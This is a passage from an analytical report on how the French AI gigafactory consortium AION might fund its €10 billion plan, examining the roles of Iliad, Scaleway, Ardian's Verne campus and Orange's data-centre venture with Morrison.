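Iliad is therefore unlikely to borrow €4 billion in its own name before 2030, but it could keep its promise in other ways, most obviously by letting a jointly owned company borrow, as OpCore can. If that company had to repay its loans from its own income, and Iliad did not control it or guarantee its debts, most of the borrowing would probably stay out of Iliad's ratio. With 30% equity and 70% debt, Iliad could support €4 billion of spending with €1.2 billion of its own money, or €240 million a year over five years. Reynaud included debt in OpCore's €2.5 billion, so he might count the pledge this way too.

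The timing of the tender also helps. The 25,000 H100 equivalents in the first phase of a Lot 1 project would cost about €1 billion at the price used earlier. Even if Iliad bought them all itself, it would need about one year's free cash flow, spread over the 18 months that the tender allows. That would be uncomfortable while the group was paying to integrate SFR, but possible.

The larger part of the €4 billion would then fall in the second phase, in 2028 or later. Fitch expects Iliad's debt to be falling again by the end of 2029. But if OpCore's building work at Montereau slips to the end of the decade, Iliad may have to pay up to €2 billion towards it in the same years as the second phase.

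## Scaleway's role in the bid

Iliad is ready to spend its money "notably through Scaleway", but this phrase leaves Scaleway's role unclear. Scaleway could organise the consortium, pass on Iliad's money, buy the chips and sell the computing time. Its work as organiser is well documented, and it has announced that it will provide AION's cloud platform. There is much less evidence that it would buy the chips.

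### What is documented and what is inferred

Scaleway started AION and found most of its early supporters. By the 2025 launch, Scaleway had the backing of Artefact, Bull, Hugging Face and two European chip designers, SiPearl and VSORA. A year later, the larger companies joined what ChannelNews described as Scaleway's initiative. Scaleway's chief executive, Damien Lucas, was still recruiting in May 2026. According to Maddyness, he told the press that Mistral, France's best-known developer of AI models, would have "a natural place" in the consortium and that talks were under way.

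Scaleway organised the bid but might not control it. When Gaillochet described who would steer AION alongside Ardian, he named the Iliad Group and Orange, not Scaleway. This may make little practical difference, since Iliad owns Scaleway, but it suggests that Iliad will make the big decisions, including how much to invest.

In the members' joint statement, which Scaleway published on its website, Lucas said his company would provide a cloud and AI platform for businesses, researchers and public bodies. Customers use this kind of software to reserve chips, load their data and run their models, so Scaleway would deal directly with many of the gigafactory's users.

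Scaleway may not be the only seller. Orange said it would bring its own sovereign cloud to the project, and Bull plans to deploy its own software platform. According to LeMagIT, all 28 companies then involved hoped to bring their own customers' work to the gigafactory. The members have not announced who would sign the contract with EuroHPC JU or how they would divide the income.

The evidence that Scaleway would channel Iliad's money is fairly good. Besides the Reuters report, TelecomTV describes Iliad as taking part in AION through its cloud division. In that case, Scaleway would spend the money, but Iliad or its lenders would have to provide it.

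The only evidence that Scaleway would buy the chips is an unsourced report in NEI Magazine. The claim is plausible because Scaleway already runs large numbers of AI chips for its own customers. But the bid's members could also form a joint company to own the chips and pay Scaleway to run the service. Scaleway would then need far less capital, and the €4 billion might go elsewhere.

### How Scaleway differs from OpCore

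Scaleway and OpCore both belong to Iliad's AI business. OpCore, which Iliad owns jointly with InfraVia, provides buildings equipped with power and cooling. Scaleway puts computers in such buildings and rents out the computing power. According to CNA's *French telco Iliad's core profit rises 2% on Italy strength* (2026), Scaleway can run its cloud and AI work on the physical capacity OpCore provides.

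In August 2026 Reynaud said that OpCore was aiming for 400 MW across Europe, most of which it had yet to build. AION plans a gigawatt, so it would need other hosts even if OpCore gave it all that capacity. This helps to explain why the plan includes Orange's and Verne's data centres. OpCore's target is also well below the 700 MW grid connection at Montereau, so it apparently does not expect to use the whole connection soon.

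OpCore's role in the project has become less certain since 2025, when Scaleway presented it as the company that would make hosting in France possible. The 2026 joint statement lists it only as one of the 19 supporters. If AION chose Montereau as its main site, Scaleway would probably pay rent to OpCore, and InfraVia would share in the profit. If it chose an Orange or Verne site, Iliad could still own the chips but would earn nothing from the building.

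Scaleway does not seem to depend on OpCore for every site. Scaleway (2026) named the suppliers of the chips, servers, network, storage and even the coolant for a new supercomputer in Sweden, but did not mention OpCore or any other owner of the building.

### How large a step AION would be

Scaleway has run AI chips on a commercial scale since 2023. When AION launched, Scaleway had nearly 5,000 of them available to researchers and start-ups, and described them as France's first private AI computing cluster.

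Scaleway announced a larger expansion in October 2026. Its new site in Copenhagen will have several thousand Nvidia B300 chips, according to TelecomTV's *Iliad’s Scaleway bangs the digital sovereignty drum*. Scaleway has not given the exact number of chips, an opening date or a cost, as Le Café du Geek's *Scaleway annonce une GPU Zone à Copenhague, avec des NVIDIA HGX B300* (2026) pointed out. The Stockholm supercomputer will have 696 AMD MI355X chips, according to Journal du Net's *AI Pulse 2026* (2026).

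Scaleway will also install VSORA's first Jotunn 8 chips, which are for inference only, in the first half of 2027. Some customers have already signed up. Scaleway has not published how many chips it will buy.

Converting AION's first 100 MW into chips makes it easier to compare with these plans. One MI355X uses about 1,400 watts, according to an AMD figure in Le Café du Geek's *Scaleway étend son infrastructure d’IA en Europe avec un supercalculateur AMD* (2026). At that rate, 100 MW could run about 71,000 chips if nothing else in the building used electricity.

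But the servers also contain ordinary processors and memory, and the network and storage need power too. If all the computing equipment together draws 2,000 watts per chip, 100 MW would run 50,000 chips. If the 100 MW is the size of the grid connection, the 85–90 MW left for computing would run 42,500–45,000.

The table uses 2,000 watts for every chip, which is probably too much for Scaleway's older ones. It also assumes that "several thousand" in Copenhagen means 5,000.

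| | AI chips | Approximate power | Share of 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaleway's chips in 2025 | Nearly 5,000 | 10 MW | 10% |
| Copenhagen | 5,000 (assumed) | 10 MW | 10% |
| Stockholm | 696 | 1.4 MW | 1.4% |
| AION's first 100 MW | 42,500–50,000 | 85–100 MW | 85–100% |

Scaleway's existing chips and the two Nordic sites would therefore use about a fifth as much power as AION's first phase. Scaleway hopes its sites in Paris, Copenhagen and Stockholm will eventually have tens of thousands of chips and tens of megawatts between them, but AION's first phase would probably still be larger than all three combined. Lucas expects the full gigawatt to roughly double the data-centre capacity available in France, according to Techzine's *French AI consortium aims for billions from European data center fund*.

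The minimum for the first phase of a Lot 1 project, about 5,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, is much closer to what Scaleway already does. The B300s in Copenhagen are from the same generation. If Scaleway installs 5,000 of them and opens the site before 2028, it will have built a site of nearly the required size before AION has to.

For AION, the most useful figure for judging Scaleway's experience would be the size of the largest single cluster it has run, because chips in Paris, Copenhagen and Stockholm are too far apart to train a large model together. Scaleway's 5,000 chips in 2025 would be less impressive if they were split among several small clusters.

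In the Swedish project, Bull will fit the racks and cooling, install the machine and maintain the hardware, while Scaleway sells the service. AION could divide the work in the same way, so the Swedish project is a small trial of the partnership. In July 2026, Scaleway bought Qarnot, which specialises in high-performance computing for engineering, simulation and research (Scaleway, 2026).

Scaleway's larger French rival, OVHcloud, is better placed on available space and power. In OVHcloud's *AI Gigafactory*, its chief executive writes that its data centres have 250 MW immediately available for AI chips, two and a half times AION's first phase, although the chips are not yet installed. OVHcloud has not joined AION, and says it would take part in the gigafactory programme only with a new consortium of companies that use a lot of AI chips themselves.

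### Customers and growth

Scaleway won several prominent customers in 2026, mostly for work that involves sensitive data. In April, France's health-data platform, which gives researchers access to medical records without patients' names, chose Scaleway to replace Microsoft as its host. The selection took two and a half months and involved more than 350 technical requirements, according to Next's *Scaleway remporte l’hébergement des données de santé à la place de Microsoft*. The platform did not disclose the value of the contract.

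In July, Airbus also chose Scaleway to host some of its applications for designing and producing aircraft, Scaleway (2026) announced. Airbus compared several suppliers on their technology, reliability and protection from non-European law. It is keeping its existing cloud providers.

The European Commission also chose Scaleway as one of four suppliers for a €180 million sovereign-cloud contract, according to Clubic's *Atos mise sur le Français Scaleway pour faire migrer les données sensibles*. In November, the IT companies Sopra Steria and Atos agreed to help their clients move to Scaleway. These agreements could bring Scaleway more business, but they do not commit anyone to a particular amount.

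The contracts are good evidence that large organisations trust Scaleway with important data, but weaker evidence that it can sell a gigafactory's computing capacity. A company that moves its business applications to Scaleway mainly needs storage and ordinary processors, and may never rent thousands of AI chips. A customer such as Corti, a Danish healthcare AI company, is closer to the kind AION needs, but is probably much smaller than Airbus.

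Scaleway's size is also unclear. In August 2026 Reynaud declined to disclose its revenue but said it was growing by more than 50% a year, CNA reported. Lellouche gives the 50% as the growth of Iliad's cloud business. Accounts filed by Scaleway would show its revenue, but none appear to be readily available.

Iliad's half-year results give a rough upper limit on Scaleway's revenue. Revenue from France, Italy and Poland adds up to the group's total of €5.24 billion, so the national figures must include Scaleway's revenue, presumably mostly under France. French revenue grew by 1.5%, or about €49 million, to €3.32 billion.

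If Scaleway grew by 50% and accounted for the whole increase in Iliad's French revenue, its half-year revenue would have risen from about €98 million to €147 million, or roughly €300 million on an annual basis. Scaleway's revenue could be larger only if Iliad's other French revenue fell, or if much of Scaleway's revenue was reported under another country.

On that estimate, the €4 billion pledge is more than 13 times Scaleway's yearly revenue. Even if the true revenue were twice as high, Scaleway could not pay for AION from its own business. Growth would not close the gap in time either, since revenue growing 50% a year would rise from €300 million to €675 million after two years, about a sixth of the pledge.

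Scaleway's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) shows that average revenue per user rose by 37% in 2024, while electricity use rose by 15.4%. The increase in revenue per user is consistent with customers buying more expensive services, such as AI computing, but total revenue also depends on the number of users.

### Lucas's case for AION

Lucas argues that Europe depends too heavily on American computing power and risks repeating its experience with cloud services. European companies came to rely on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and local providers then found it hard to catch up. At AION's press conference he said that most of the world's computing power was on American soil. Maddyness quoted him as saying 80%, while LeMagIT reported 90%. Neither gave a source for the figure, so it is best treated as approximate.

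He calls an AI gigafactory a "token factory". Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and produce, and AI companies often charge by the token. In a June 2026 interview, summarised in Univers Freebox's *« Le match n’est pas plié »* (2026), he said that Europe already had researchers, engineers, industrial companies and low-carbon electricity. He argued that all of these would depend on infrastructure abroad if Europe had no computing power of its own.

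Lucas wants Scaleway to provide the computers on which other European companies can develop their AI services, and the company does not intend to create a French rival to ChatGPT. He also wants European and French public bodies to place the first orders, to help the industry get started. On the environmental impact, he argues that someone will build these data centres in any case, and that Europe can run them on cleaner electricity than many other regions.

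Lucas's argument is strongest on the need for computing capacity that someone in Europe controls. It is weaker as a case for AION in particular, because OVHcloud or another consortium could also provide European capacity. The argument also depends on who owns the computers as much as where they are. American companies own many data centres in Europe, so a European location does not guarantee European control.

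#### Immunity from foreign law

Lucas defines Scaleway's aim more narrowly than "sovereignty". Journal du Net reported that he told an audience in October that he did not know what sovereignty was, and that Scaleway stood for "total technological independence" and immunity from extraterritorial laws (laws that a country applies outside its borders). His main example is the American Cloud Act, which in some cases lets US authorities require an American provider to hand over data, even data stored in Europe.

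A European owner offers protection here because the law targets the company that controls the data. Airbus's choice shows that some customers value this. But French judges have not automatically ruled out American-owned providers. Next reported that in March 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that American law posed a risk to the health-data platform while Microsoft hosted it, but found the safeguards sufficient.

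Scaleway also had less formal proof of its immunity than some rivals. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards the SecNumCloud label to cloud services that meet its security standards and are protected from extraterritorial law. Scaleway began the qualification process in January 2025 and had not finished when it won the health-data contract, as CommentCaMarche's *Adieu Microsoft* (2026) noted. Scaleway accepted that the contract requires the label.

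OVHcloud obtained the label for a third service in September 2026, and Numspot, a newer competitor, obtained its first. According to Alliancy's *Numspot qualifie son IaaS, OVHcloud ajoute une troisième offre*, a French decree of April 2026 tightened the rules for hosting some sensitive government data, which makes the label more valuable. Scaleway did not claim the label for the Copenhagen site, and ANSSI would presumably have to assess AION's platform too. If AION opened without the label, it could lose some of the French public customers who care most about Lucas's argument.

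#### The American chips

Independence from American technology is much harder than independence from American law. Le Café du Geek observed that the Swedish supercomputer's operator and location are European, but most of its parts are not. AMD, the network supplier HPE and the storage supplier VAST Data are American, and the servers come from a subsidiary of Taiwan's Gigabyte. Copenhagen will use Nvidia chips. AION also plans to offer chips from Nvidia and AMD, alongside those of SiPearl and VSORA.

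This does not defeat the legal argument, because Nvidia and AMD sell the chips but do not normally hold the customers' data. A Cloud Act request to either company would not give US authorities the same access as one to an American cloud provider.

The hardware matters more if the danger is a "kill switch", where Washington cuts Europe off from American technology. Chips already in a data centre would probably keep working, but Scaleway might be unable to buy more, replace broken ones or get software updates. AION would be particularly exposed because it plans to expand for years after its first phase.

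Journal du Net presents Scaleway's AMD and VSORA services as a real backup against this risk, but AMD offers only partial protection. Buying from both Nvidia and AMD helps Scaleway if one company has a shortage or raises its prices, but the US government could restrict exports from both. VSORA gives better protection, though only for inference, so a customer training a large model would still depend on American chips.

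Emmanuel Le Roux, Bull's chief executive, sees this as a reason to build the gigafactory. He told LeMagIT that Europe would never have its own Nvidia, or be fully sovereign, unless its start-ups got the chance to produce at scale. AION could give them their first big orders. But Reynaud has also promised customers the best available processors, and any European chips AION buys for strategic reasons will have to compete with those. The members have not said how much of the gigafactory they would reserve for European chips.

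## Ardian and its data-centre company Verne

If Scaleway buys the chips, someone else has to pay for the buildings and power connections, most likely Ardian. Crellin and Marchandon reported that Benoît Gaillochet named Ardian among the private investors he expected to fund AION alongside banks and the EU, but he did not say how much Ardian would invest.

That expectation did not commit Ardian to anything. LeMagIT went a little further, reporting that Ardian would help finance the installation and that every partner would have to contribute. In the joint statement on EDF's website, Gaillochet offered only Ardian's "industrial and financial expertise", which could mean capital or advice.

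### How an infrastructure fund invests

Ardian mostly invests other people's money. Its French company, Ardian France (2025), lists public bodies, institutions, pension funds and private investors among the clients. The group manages or advises on $200 billion for them, but much of that is already in companies, loans and property, so the total is a poor guide to how much AION could get.

Ardian would most naturally invest in AION through its infrastructure funds. Investors such as pension funds and insurers promise a sum to a fund, and the manager draws on it as investment opportunities arise. The manager buys assets that should last for decades, such as airports or power plants, and borrows part of the price. Income from the assets pays the interest and gives the investors a return. After some years, the fund sells the assets and distributes the proceeds to the investors.

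As an owner, the fund bears losses before its lenders do, so its manager looks for secure income, ideally from a long contract with a reliable customer. In 2026 the infrastructure investor Arcus agreed to buy a 6 MW data centre in London from Verne, Ardian's data-centre company. An Arcus director praised the site's "stable contracted revenues", according to Data Centre & Network News' *Verne agrees Arcus acquisition of Volta Data Centres*.

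Clients committed $20 billion to Ardian for infrastructure in 2025, of which $13.5 billion went into its sixth infrastructure fund, IPE Real Assets reported. The rest is for co-investments, in which clients put extra money into particular deals alongside the fund. Ardian had invested more than 40% of the fund by then, in Heathrow Airport, Verne and other companies, according to PE Insights' *Ardian amasses $20bn in record fund to power Europe's energy and transport*.

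At most $8.1 billion, or about €7 billion, was therefore left in the fund itself. That could cover the missing €6 billion, but a fund spreads its money to limit losses, and this one also invests in energy and transport.

### The campus near Paris

Ardian bought Verne in March 2024 for up to £450 million, part of which depends on Verne's earnings in 2026, according to PE Insights' *Ardian acquires data centre platform Verne in £450m deal*. Verne's original business was a 24 MW campus on a former NATO site in Iceland. Verne (2024) announced that Ardian had promised up to $1.2 billion more for expansion across Northern Europe, supported by new bank loans.

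On 1 June 2026, twelve days after AION's press conference, Ardian and Verne announced their 500 MW campus near Paris at Choose France, the government's annual investment summit. It would cost up to €5 billion. Ardian expects a first phase of "approximately 200+ MW" by 2030, while Business France's *9th Summit Press Kit* (2026) puts it at about 250 MW. Even 200 MW would be more than eight times the capacity of the Icelandic campus. BeBeez's *Ardian & Verne target 500MW data center campus in France* (2026) notes that the campus would be Verne's first project in France.

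#### Who would pay for it

Around a third of the investment would be equity and the rest debt, according to the Financial Times' *French private equity group Ardian backs €5bn AI 'gigafactory' outside Paris*. If Ardian spends the full €5 billion, about €1.7 billion would come from owners and €3.3 billion from lenders.

The $1.2 billion that Ardian promised Verne in 2024 is worth about €1 billion. Even if Verne had spent none of that money and Ardian let Verne use it in France, it would not cover the equity. Ardian would need more from its fund or from co-investors. Investing €1.7 billion in equity would take about a quarter of the €7 billion that the fund had left in 2025, which is a lot for one site, although Ardian would not need it all at once.

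Ardian also plans to invest up to €3 billion in French renewable energy through two companies it controls, Akuo and GreenYellow. Mathias Burghardt, the head of Ardian France, told the Financial Times that this was meant to prevent a backlash over the data centre's electricity use. Ardian describes the investment as separate, so the €3 billion should not count towards AION.

The announcement names the construction and telecoms group Bouygues and the bank Crédit Agricole as partners in developing the site. Crédit Agricole also supports AION, which makes it an obvious possible lender, but Ardian did not say that the bank had agreed to lend anything.

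#### The site and its power

Ardian has said only that the campus is within one of France's largest industrial hubs. The *Verne* entry in Baxtel's data-centre database places it at Villaroche, south-east of Paris, with expansions continuing until 2036. Neither Ardian nor Verne has confirmed this. If Baxtel is right, the campus would be about 29 km from Montereau, where OpCore plans to build.

The Financial Times reports that the data centre would take up about 20% of the site, with research and industrial units on the rest. Some of the €5 billion may therefore pay for buildings unrelated to computing.

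Meeting the 2030 date depends on getting a grid connection. Loupia (2026) reported in *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France* that data-centre operators wait up to nine years for a connection in the most congested parts of the Paris region. That is longer than it takes to get permits and build the site. A project that joined the queue in June 2026 and waited nine years would get power in 2035.

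Burghardt said he was confident that Verne would have its connection by 2030. He could well be right if the site already has a place in the queue or lies outside the most congested areas, but Ardian has not said whether either is true.

#### Customers

Ardian and Verne named no customers for the campus. A rival project at Fouju, also south-east of Paris, already has the AI developer Mistral as a customer. Mistral secured up to 200 MW there on the day of Ardian's announcement, according to *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux. An infrastructure fund and its banks would like to see a commitment of that size before they build.

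Burghardt expects the campus to attract American hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, as well as European customers. He argued that political concerns about digital sovereignty mean the hyperscalers need European partners. Letting space to them makes commercial sense for Ardian, because a hyperscaler could fill a whole building and is very likely to pay its rent. It is harder to reconcile with AION, whose members want to reduce Europe's dependence on these companies. Any part of the campus let to hyperscalers would presumably fall outside the gigafactory.

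### What the €5 billion would buy

Ardian did not say whether its budget includes chips. Other projects in France suggest that it does not.

Fouju is the clearest comparison because an unsigned document published by LaFibre.info (2026) breaks down its cost. The campus company would spend €300 million on shared infrastructure, and data-centre developers would spend €12–15 billion on the data centres. Operators and their customers would then spend up to €35 billion on equipment. The total of about €50 billion matches the figure in Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*.

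The table compares Fouju with Verne's campus and three other projects announced at Choose France. The amounts for those three come from Business France.

| Project | Cost | Power | Cost per MW | Chips included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Group, several French sites | Up to €4 billion | 500 MW | €8 million | Not stated |
| Verne, Paris region | Up to €5 billion | 500 MW | €10 million | Not stated |
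| Fouju, data centres only | €12–15 billion | 1,400 MW | €9–11 million | No |
| SoftBank, several French sites | Up to €75 billion | 5,000 MW | €15 million | Not stated |
| Nebius, Béthune | Over €8 billion | 240 MW | Over €33 million | Apparently |
| Fouju, everything | About €50 billion | 1,400 MW | €36 million | Yes |

Companies do not all measure power in the same way, so small differences mean little. But the figures for the buildings at Fouju and for the complete campus differ by more than a factor of three, and Verne's price is clearly at the lower end. Nebius, which rents out computing power and whose budget covers cloud infrastructure, is at the upper end.

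Verne's €5 billion therefore almost certainly pays for buildings, power and cooling. The comparison is further evidence that AION's €10 billion for a gigawatt does not cover most of the chips.

### Why a fund may prefer buildings to chips

Chips lose their value much sooner than buildings, so they have to earn back their cost faster. Suppose an investor spends €1 billion on a building that lasts 25 years and €1 billion on chips that last five. To recover the money, before any interest or profit, the building has to earn €40 million a year and the chips €200 million.

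The difference matters most if demand is lower than expected. If the main customer leaves after three years, the building's owner still has 22 years to find another, and companies facing a nine-year queue for power will probably be interested. The chips' owner has two years left and must compete with newer machines.

The EU's order would run for five years, which in this example is the whole life of the chips but only a fifth of the building's. Ardian would probably want a tenant to sign a much longer lease. If Scaleway were the tenant, it would have to keep paying rent after the EU's payments stopped, even if it had not found other customers.

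Scaleway may be too small to make that promise alone. A 100 MW building would cost about €1 billion at Verne's price. If the yearly rent were 10% of that, Scaleway would owe €100 million a year, about a third of its estimated revenue. Ardian and its lenders might ask Iliad to guarantee the rent, which would expose Iliad to some of the risk of the building as well as the risk of the chips.

Ardian has not ruled out paying for chips. Verne has sold high-performance computing services as well as space for customers' own machines, so it has some experience of the riskier business of selling computing. A long contract with a strong customer could also make chips safe enough for a cautious investor. But the budget Ardian has announced fits a company that rents out data-centre space, not one that also buys the chips.

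### Whether the campus counts towards AION's €10 billion

Ardian has announced that the campus will be one of the sites supporting AION's bid, and Business France says it is designed to be an AI gigafactory. At least part of the campus is therefore meant for AION, but no member has said that the €10 billion includes the €5 billion.

If all of Verne's €5 billion counted towards AION, it and Iliad's €4 billion would total €9 billion, and AION would have very little left to raise. That seems unlikely, because Ardian also wants to let space to American companies and did not make the campus conditional on the EU's choice. AION would more likely use part of the campus, with the rest operating alongside it as an ordinary commercial data centre.

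The next table shows what different shares would contribute, assuming every megawatt costs the same and a third of the money is equity. The smallest share is the grid capacity a full-size Lot 1 site needs.

| Part of the campus that AION counts | Cost | Equity | Debt | Left of the €6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Lot 1 site, 133–141 MW | €1.3–1.4 billion | €0.4–0.5 billion | €0.9 billion | €4.6–4.7 billion |
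| First phase, 200–250 MW | €2–2.5 billion | €0.7–0.8 billion | €1.3–1.7 billion | €3.5–4 billion |
| Whole campus, 500 MW | €5 billion | €1.7 billion | €3.3 billion | €1 billion |

The first two cases are more realistic than the third, but both probably understate the cost, because much of a campus's spending on land and the grid connection usually comes with its first buildings. The campus would open too late for AION's first phase, so Ardian would have to invest in another partner's site to contribute to that phase.

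### What this implies for the other €6 billion

Ardian has published no figure for AION, so what follows is inference. In the simplest division, Iliad would buy the chips and Ardian would pay for the buildings that house them. At Fouju, equipment costs 2.3 to 2.9 times as much as the data centres. If AION had the same ratio and Iliad spent its whole €4 billion on equipment, the buildings would cost €1.4–1.7 billion.

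Ardian could afford that. If equity covered one-third of the cost, Ardian's fund and co-investors would need to provide around €500 million, and banks would lend about €1 billion. The complete gigafactory would then cost €5.4–5.7 billion, somewhat above the EU's minimum estimate of €4–5 billion.

That would still leave €4.3–4.6 billion of the advertised €10 billion without an obvious source. Most of it would presumably pay for the later expansion towards a gigawatt. Ardian could fund more of those buildings, but if it financed the entire €6 billion in the same way as Verne's campus, it and its co-investors would need to raise €2 billion of equity and borrow €4 billion from banks. They would have little reason to do so before customers had signed up for the space.

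## Orange and its data-centre venture with Morrison

Orange is the third company that Gaillochet said would steer AION. Its 2025 revenue was €40.4 billion, nearly four times Iliad's current annual rate. Orange does not appear to have said how much it would put into the project.

### What Orange has offered

In the joint statement on EDF's website, Orange's chief executive, Christel Heydemann, said that joining AION reflected a "strong conviction that Europe needs collective action" on AI. She said Orange would contribute its sovereign cloud and "trusted AI capabilities". She praised France's digital infrastructure in general, but did not offer money or Orange's own data centres. LeMagIT reported that those data centres would host part of AION. FrenchWeb's *Ardian, Orange, EDF, Capgemini rejoignent AION pour créer une “gigafactory” AI* groups Orange with Iliad and Scaleway as the cloud and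 telecoms members, and describes Ardian as having the central role in financing.

Heydemann had described Orange's assets in more detail on 16 April 2026, five weeks before the AION announcement, in sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 28*, 2026). Orange's Cloud Avenue service holds the SecNumCloud label, which Scaleway still lacked that spring. Orange also owns half of Bleu, a company it set up with Capgemini to sell Microsoft's cloud software from data centres in France. Cloud Avenue could help AION reach public customers who require the label, although AION's own platform would probably need a separate assessment.

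Orange also runs 600,000 km of fibre on land, and Heydemann said it was extending this network partly to meet demand from AI companies. AION will need fast links between its sites, but most of Orange's network already exists, so it would do little to fill the €6 billion gap.

Orange could also bring customers. Heydemann told the inquiry that a long-term commercial commitment was worth almost as much as investing capital, because a project needs buyers for its business plan to work. She was explaining why Orange would not buy shares in satellite companies, but the same reasoning could apply to AION. If Orange promised to buy or resell a fixed amount of computing time, AION could show that contract to lenders alongside the EU's order. Orange has not announced any such commitment.

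Orange's share of the SFR purchase is about €5.5 billion, and Heydemann put the cost of taking control of MasOrange, its Spanish joint venture, at more than €4 billion. She said Orange could afford both kinds of deal. But spending nearly €10 billion on telecoms acquisitions gives Orange good reason to look for a way into AI that uses little of its own cash.

### The venture with Morrison

Orange announced on 27 July 2026, three days before the EU opened its tender, that it had signed an exclusivity agreement with Morrison, a New Zealand infrastructure investor, to create a data-centre company in France. Each would own half of the company, according to Reuters' *Orange, Morrison plan French data centre venture to meet AI demand*.

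Orange would contribute five existing data centres on four sites. Two sites are in the Paris suburbs, at Chevilly-Larue and Aubervilliers, and the others are at Val-de-Reuil in Normandy and near Chartres, south-west of Paris. In April Heydemann said Orange's three main French data centres were in Normandy and near Chartres, so the venture would apparently take over the core of Orange's French hosting business.

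The partners want to reach 400 MW, which Orange describes as nearly ten times its current capacity, so the five sites must have a little over 40 MW between them today. The €3 billion investment programme works out at €7.5 million per megawatt. That is less than the €10 million at Verne's campus and far too little to include many AI chips. The venture would provide buildings, power and cooling, and its customers would bring their own computers.

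#### Who puts in what

The €3 billion includes assets Orange already owns, along with equity from Morrison and debt, according to Orange's announcement, which does not give the amount of each. The only published estimate of Morrison's share comes from the union CFE-CGC Orange, which opposes the deal. According to ChannelNews' *Orange : la coentreprise de datacenters avec Morrison critiquée*, the union says Morrison would contribute only €375 million and the venture itself would borrow most of the financing.

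The union's figure is plausible. If Orange's sites were also worth €375 million, the partners would have equal stakes and the venture would borrow the rest.

| Source | Amount | New cash? |
|---|---|---|
| Orange's five data centres | €375 million (assumed equal to Morrison's share) | No |
| Morrison's equity | €375 million (CFE-CGC's figure) | Yes |
| Debt | €2.25 billion | Yes |
| Total | €3 billion | €2.6 billion |

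Debt would then make up 75% of the total, compared with about two-thirds at Verne's campus. If Orange's sites are worth more than Morrison's contribution, Orange might receive a payment to even out the shares. Heydemann said the venture would allow Orange to "unlock the value of our existing assets", which would fit either arrangement. In both cases, Orange could expand its data centres almost tenfold without necessarily investing any new cash.

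Orange also plans to use the equity method of accounting, so it would report its half of the venture as a single investment and would not add the venture's loans to its own debt. Lenders would depend mainly on the venture's income for repayment unless Orange or Morrison guaranteed the loans.

The venture would therefore need reliable tenants. At 4.125%, the rate Iliad paid on its July bonds, €2.25 billion of debt would cost about €93 million a year in interest. Orange would be the first tenant, because it intends to keep its own services in the buildings. The law firm Orrick helped negotiate the deal's service agreements, including transitional ones, according to its *Morrison Announces 400 MW Data Center Joint Venture with Orange* (2026). Even if Orange used all of today's capacity, the venture would have to find customers for roughly another 360 MW.

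#### Whether the partners have signed

No report of a final signature had appeared by early December 2026. In July the partners expected to sign by the end of the year and complete the deal in the first quarter of 2027. They first had to consult employee representatives and obtain regulatory approvals. In late November the CFE-CGC union complained that Orange was presenting the venture as settled before the consultation had finished, ChannelNews reported.

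Orange has inaugurated an extension at Amilly, near Chartres, with four additional server rooms, two of them in operation, according to Telecompaper's *Orange-Morrison venture moves ahead with French data centre expansion plan*. The article calls this the first expansion carried out with Morrison, but Orange had probably started the work by itself, since the two companies had announced their exclusivity agreement only four months earlier.

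#### The unions' objections

Three unions oppose the venture. The CGT FAPT's representative on Orange's board voted against it, according to the union's *Data Centers d'Orange* (2026). The union points out that when Orange moved its mobile-phone masts into a separate company, Totem, in 2021, it said it would keep a majority, whereas it would own only half of the data-centre venture.

In April, Heydemann told the inquiry that Orange, unlike other European operators, had not sold any of its infrastructure, including its data centres. She called this choice costly but a strength. But three months later she was proposing to share ownership of Orange's main French data centres with a foreign investor.

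CFE-CGC argues that Orange could fund the expansion itself, since it paid nearly €10 billion in dividends between 2021 and 2025. Orange probably could, if it spread the spending over several years, but it would have to borrow more or pay shareholders less while also buying its share of SFR.

The CFDT union's objections in *PROJET COENTREPRISE DATA CENTERS* matter more for AION. The union says Orange has failed to fill its data centres in ten years and plans to keep the same sales arrangements. If so, the venture's growth plan is optimistic, though AION might find some space available early. The union also says that mostly non-European funding would automatically disqualify the venture from the current version of SecNumCloud.

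The second claim may go too far. The label covers cloud services, and Orange would keep running its own services in areas under its control. Orange also says Morrison will have no access to the servers or the data on them. But it has not published an opinion from ANSSI, the agency that awards the label, on whether a landlord that is half foreign-owned would be acceptable.

### Whether AION could rent space from the venture

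Orange's announcement does not mention AION, so any link between the venture and AION is an inference. The inference is fairly strong because LeMagIT had already named Orange's data centres among AION's sites, and the venture would take over the main ones.

Under such an arrangement, the venture would borrow money to extend one of its sites. Scaleway, or whichever company owned AION's chips, would sign a long lease on the space and install the chips there. The rent would repay the lenders, and Orange and Morrison would share what was left. Orange would take part in AION as a landlord, using land and buildings it already had.

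At the venture's average price, a building for a full-size Lot 1 site (133–141 MW) would cost €1–1.1 billion. If the venture paid for it, the missing €6 billion would fall to about €5 billion, though AION would still pay for the building eventually, through the rent. As at Verne's campus, the lenders might want Iliad to guarantee the lease.

Orange's sites have a clear advantage over Verne's because they are already operating. The first phase of a Lot 1 project needs only 15–30 MW, but has to open around the end of 2028. Orange's five data centres average about 8 MW, so Orange would probably have to enlarge one, but that should still be quicker than starting on an empty site. The CFDT warns that Orange has played down the cost of adapting the buildings to AI equipment, which needs water cooling.

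The second phase would be more difficult. The venture's 400 MW target averages 100 MW for each of its four sites, so one of them would have to grow well beyond that to host a full-size gigafactory. Orange has not said how it will divide the capacity. Chartres and Val-de-Reuil look more suitable than the two suburban sites, where land is scarcer and the wait for a grid connection may be longer.

AION has to document its claim to the main site in its bid, but the Morrison deal may not be complete by the Lot 1 deadline of 4 February 2027. Orange might still own the site at that point, but the venture would own it by the time AION signed a contract with the EU. AION would be wise to get Morrison's agreement as well as Orange's.

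The venture might also supply part of AION's one-gigawatt target. The venture's 400 MW and Verne's 500 MW total 900 MW and together cost €8 billion, not counting anything at Montereau. AION could get close to its target by combining data centres that its members want to build anyway. But both projects are also intended to attract other customers.

### Rivals in the same consortium

Orange and Iliad compete for phone, internet and cloud customers but are partners in AION and in the purchase of SFR. Heydemann's testimony suggests why she might accept a competitor as a partner. She told the inquiry that AI gave Europe a chance to regain some digital sovereignty, but only if companies could invest enough to reach the necessary scale. A gigawatt of data-centre capacity, including chips, would cost far more than either company could finance alone.

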